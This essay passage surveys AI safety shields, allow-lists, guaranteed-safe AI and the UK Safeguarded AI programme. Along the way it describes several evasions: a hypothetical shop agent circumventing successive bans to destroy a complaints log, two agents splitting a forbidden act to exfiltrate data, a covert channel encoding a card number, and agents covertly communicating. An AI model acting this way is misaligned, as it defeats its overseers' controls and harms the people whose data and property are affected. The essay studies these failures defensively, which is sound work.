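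### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose the server's disk is nearly full and the agent has to free some space. The largest file is a log of customer complaints, and the agent proposes to delete it. The shop adds a rule against deleting the log. The agent then erases the log's contents but leaves the file in place. The shop forbids that too, and the agent moves the log to a temporary folder that the server clears every night.

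According to Arbital's encyclopaedia entry on AI alignment, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if an action X best serves an agent's goal and the designer penalises X, the next-best action may be X′, the most similar one that escapes the penalty. A later copy of the entry gives the example of an AI meant to make people happy, whose designers have to patch its behaviour repeatedly.

A patch changes the agent's options but not its goal. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned action probably scored highly. Similar actions tend to score well for the same reasons, and they may be just as dangerous. Formally, the agent maximises a function U(*x*) over all actions *x* outside a forbidden set B. If U changes gradually and its peak lies inside B, the best remaining action is often just outside B.

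This argument is strong against rules that list forbidden acts but weaker against a classical shield, whose correctness theorem holds even for a learner written to break the rule. All three of the agent's methods make the log's contents unrecoverable. A shield for the rule "the contents of the log must always be recoverable" would therefore block the first two, and it would block the third if its environment model included the nightly clearing of the folder. An agent that searches widely for ways to reach its goal is thus also searching for anything the designer left out of the model.

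Some agents search harder than others for ways around a restriction. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an evolution strategy learned to get past its supervisor, while Q-learning didn't. This searching can also be useful. When a guardrail rejects a booking, the company wants the agent to find the nearest permitted flight.

### Allow-lists and least privilege

The usual reply, which comes from computer security, is to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else (an *allow-list*), instead of listing only what it may not do (a *block-list*). If the designer leaves something off an allow-list, the agent can't do part of its job, and somebody will probably notice and ask for the missing permission, whereas an omission from a block-list can let the agent do damage. The related principle of *least privilege* is to give each program only the permissions its task requires.

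For the shop, this means replacing the shell with a few specific tools. One might restart the website, another compress logs older than 30 days, and a third pay any of six approved suppliers. None of them can delete the complaints log, so the shop doesn't need to think of every way of deleting it. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, describes a design of this kind, in which the language model only proposes actions and a small, predictable program with fixed permissions carries them out. An algorithm can then check rules such as "never delete outside a jailed path" by assuming the language model might propose anything, which is how a safety game treats the learner.

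Checking actions against rules also helps when someone else is steering the agent. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) presents an analyser that checks each action against fixed rules instead of trying to detect malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails. An agent deceived by such an instruction still can't carry out a forbidden action, but the guarantee covers only the stated rules.

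An allow-list restricts an agent only as much as its most permissive entry does. If it includes a tool that runs any Python program, the agent regains shell access. An entry that looks harmless can also permit too much. Suppose the agent may read 20 approved web pages but may not send anything. Each choice of page conveys one of 20 signals to anyone who can observe the requests, and 13 requests are enough to encode a 16-digit card number, since 20¹³ is greater than 10¹⁶. *SoK* lists other difficulties that narrowing the list does not remove, including the growth in the number of states over long tasks and information that the shield can't observe.

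The main drawback is that the agent can no longer do whatever comes up, which may be what the shop wanted it for. Narrow systems may also not stay narrow. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that an AI released purely as a tool needs only a loop to become an agent. He expects somebody to ask it for the best next action, written as robot commands, then run those commands and ask again.

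### Why separately shielded agents may be unsafe together

Suppose the shop now uses two agents, each with its own shield, and both can pay from an account that contains £600. Both agents propose to spend £400 at the same moment. Each shield correctly checks that the balance covers its own agent's payment and approves it, but together the two payments leave the account £200 overdrawn.

Agents can also divide a forbidden act between them. One agent might be allowed to read customer records but not to send anything outside the company, while another can send emails but can't open the records. If the first writes a customer's address into a shared draft and the second emails the draft to someone outside, the address leaves the company without either agent breaking its rule.

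The correctness theorem still holds for each shield, but the other agent is now part of the environment, so the environment model must include everything that agent can do. If each shield's model allows the other agent to spend the whole £600 at any moment, the shield has to block every payment. If each model limits the other agent to £300, both agents can safely spend up to £300, but only if both shields enforce that limit from the start.

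A single shield over both agents avoids these assumptions, but each added agent multiplies the number of states the shield must cover. Könighofer and colleagues note that when agents are distributed and each has only its own observations, most verification problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them in every case. Researchers have nevertheless built centralised and decentralised shields for particular systems.

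The agents may be able to communicate, although assuming they can't would simplify the analysis. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a large group of supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Narrow tools make an agent easier to shield by making its world smaller. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, take the opposite approach and propose to describe much more of the world. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, has three parts:

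- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

A shield has small versions of the same parts in its environment model, its rule, and the algorithm that solves the game. The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. The water tank's shield would score well on the scale for verifiers, where an exact proof reaches level 9 of 10. Its rule would reach only level 3 of 7 on the scale for specifications, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

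The case for the proposal starts with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Testing is also reliable only if future conditions resemble the test conditions, which is doubtful if the AI changes the world or can recognise when it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better structural theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

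As with a shield, the approach involves checking what the AI proposes to do, which doesn't require understanding the AI. The world model can specify a range of things a person might do instead of predicting their behavior exactly. The AI must then be safe for everything in that range, much as a safety game requires safety against every move the environment player can make. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the world model for errors while the system runs, keeping a backup controller ready, and approving the AI only for a limited period at a time.

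They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Small risks add up over a long run, so a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. Someone also has to justify the value of ε for situations that haven't occurred yet.

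The second reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, and if it can do that, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI only needs to predict its plan's consequences well enough to succeed, and it can make corrections along the way. A verifier has to rule out every serious way the plan could cause harm, including ways that don't affect whether the plan succeeds.

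Their third reply is the most convincing. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets regulators and the public read and challenge them. This is a reason to state assumptions clearly, but it doesn't show how strong a guarantee they can support.

### What the critics say

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Makers of self-driving cars also verify parts of their systems, but none has proved that its cars won't crash.

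Dickson's second argument is about the scale of the modelling. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the example of a system that verifies that a DNA sequence has an acceptably low risk of harmful uses. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do requires simulating years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of it as a starting point, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

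A commenter on Dickson's post objected that it attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made, since they also propose machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Their paper contains both ideas. The narrower one is much more feasible, because a machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating the human body. But someone could look for a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

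Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a proof of safety relative to a world model moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers examine specific threats directly, and argues in the same talk that a neural network's billions of parameters are far too many for today's verification tools. This second objection applies to proposals to prove things about the network itself, but not to designs that verify only the AI's proposed actions. One way around it is to replace the network. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a program that extracted the algorithm from a small network trained to add numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

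To make world models easier to trust, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version of it. Algorithms could then analyse the symbolic version and measure how far it departs from the predictive model. The proposal is a research plan based on partial results. It would make errors easier to find and correct, but measurements taken under one set of conditions may not hold under another, as with shields built from data.

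### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) describes its original aim as showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was supposed to build consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper", which would check its proposals much as a shield does.

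In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million strand that would have developed specialised AI for the purpose, and moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

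In early 2026, the programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, but let the first-round projects finish. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this proved wrong. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

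The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A further call is for teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs. Each team will receive £2.5–3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and independent experts try to break what they build.

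The change moves ARIA's programme towards problems where the method is most likely to work, although ARIA did not give failure of the method as a reason for it. People designed the software and can describe exactly what each instruction should do, which they cannot do for the weather or an energy company's customers. There is also good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Ammann's letter cites an American military programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. The cancelled round would have provided more evidence about guarantees in the physical world, which are the ones critics doubt.

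### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for most uses. Specialists needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core with 9,300 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced that work. Ammann reports that in a 2025 test with over 12,000 specifications, general-purpose AI models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

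Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small conventional program checks each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough for this. In the earlier proof for a braking train, a person had to find the right invariant. A shield's designer can have an AI search for one instead, and the checker will reject it if it is wrong. Ammann expects such certificates to be useful for systems with too many states to examine one by one, including power grids controlled by neural networks.

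If proofs were easy to produce, they would help the shop most with the conditions that concern software. An AI could prove that every payment goes through the payment tool and that the agent's account cannot change the shield. Such proofs would make the narrower tools more trustworthy and might let the shop offer the agent more of them.

A proof can't show that the provider's prices will stay the same or that the order database is the only place where customers' orders exist. It also can't show that the specification expresses what people want. For example, a program that didn't compress anything would satisfy the zlib theorem, because decompressing would return the same file. *Containment Verification* describes a subtler failure, in which the verifier accepts a proof even though nothing monitors the running system's safety-relevant behaviour. It recommends also checking that each safety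 rule applies to something that can happen.

Ammann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people need better ways to examine them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise specifications or find cases where two versions of a rule give different answers. For instance, it might point out that a customer has asked the shop to erase the only copy of an order. If one version of the shop's deletion rule would allow this and another would forbid it, the owner would have to choose between them.
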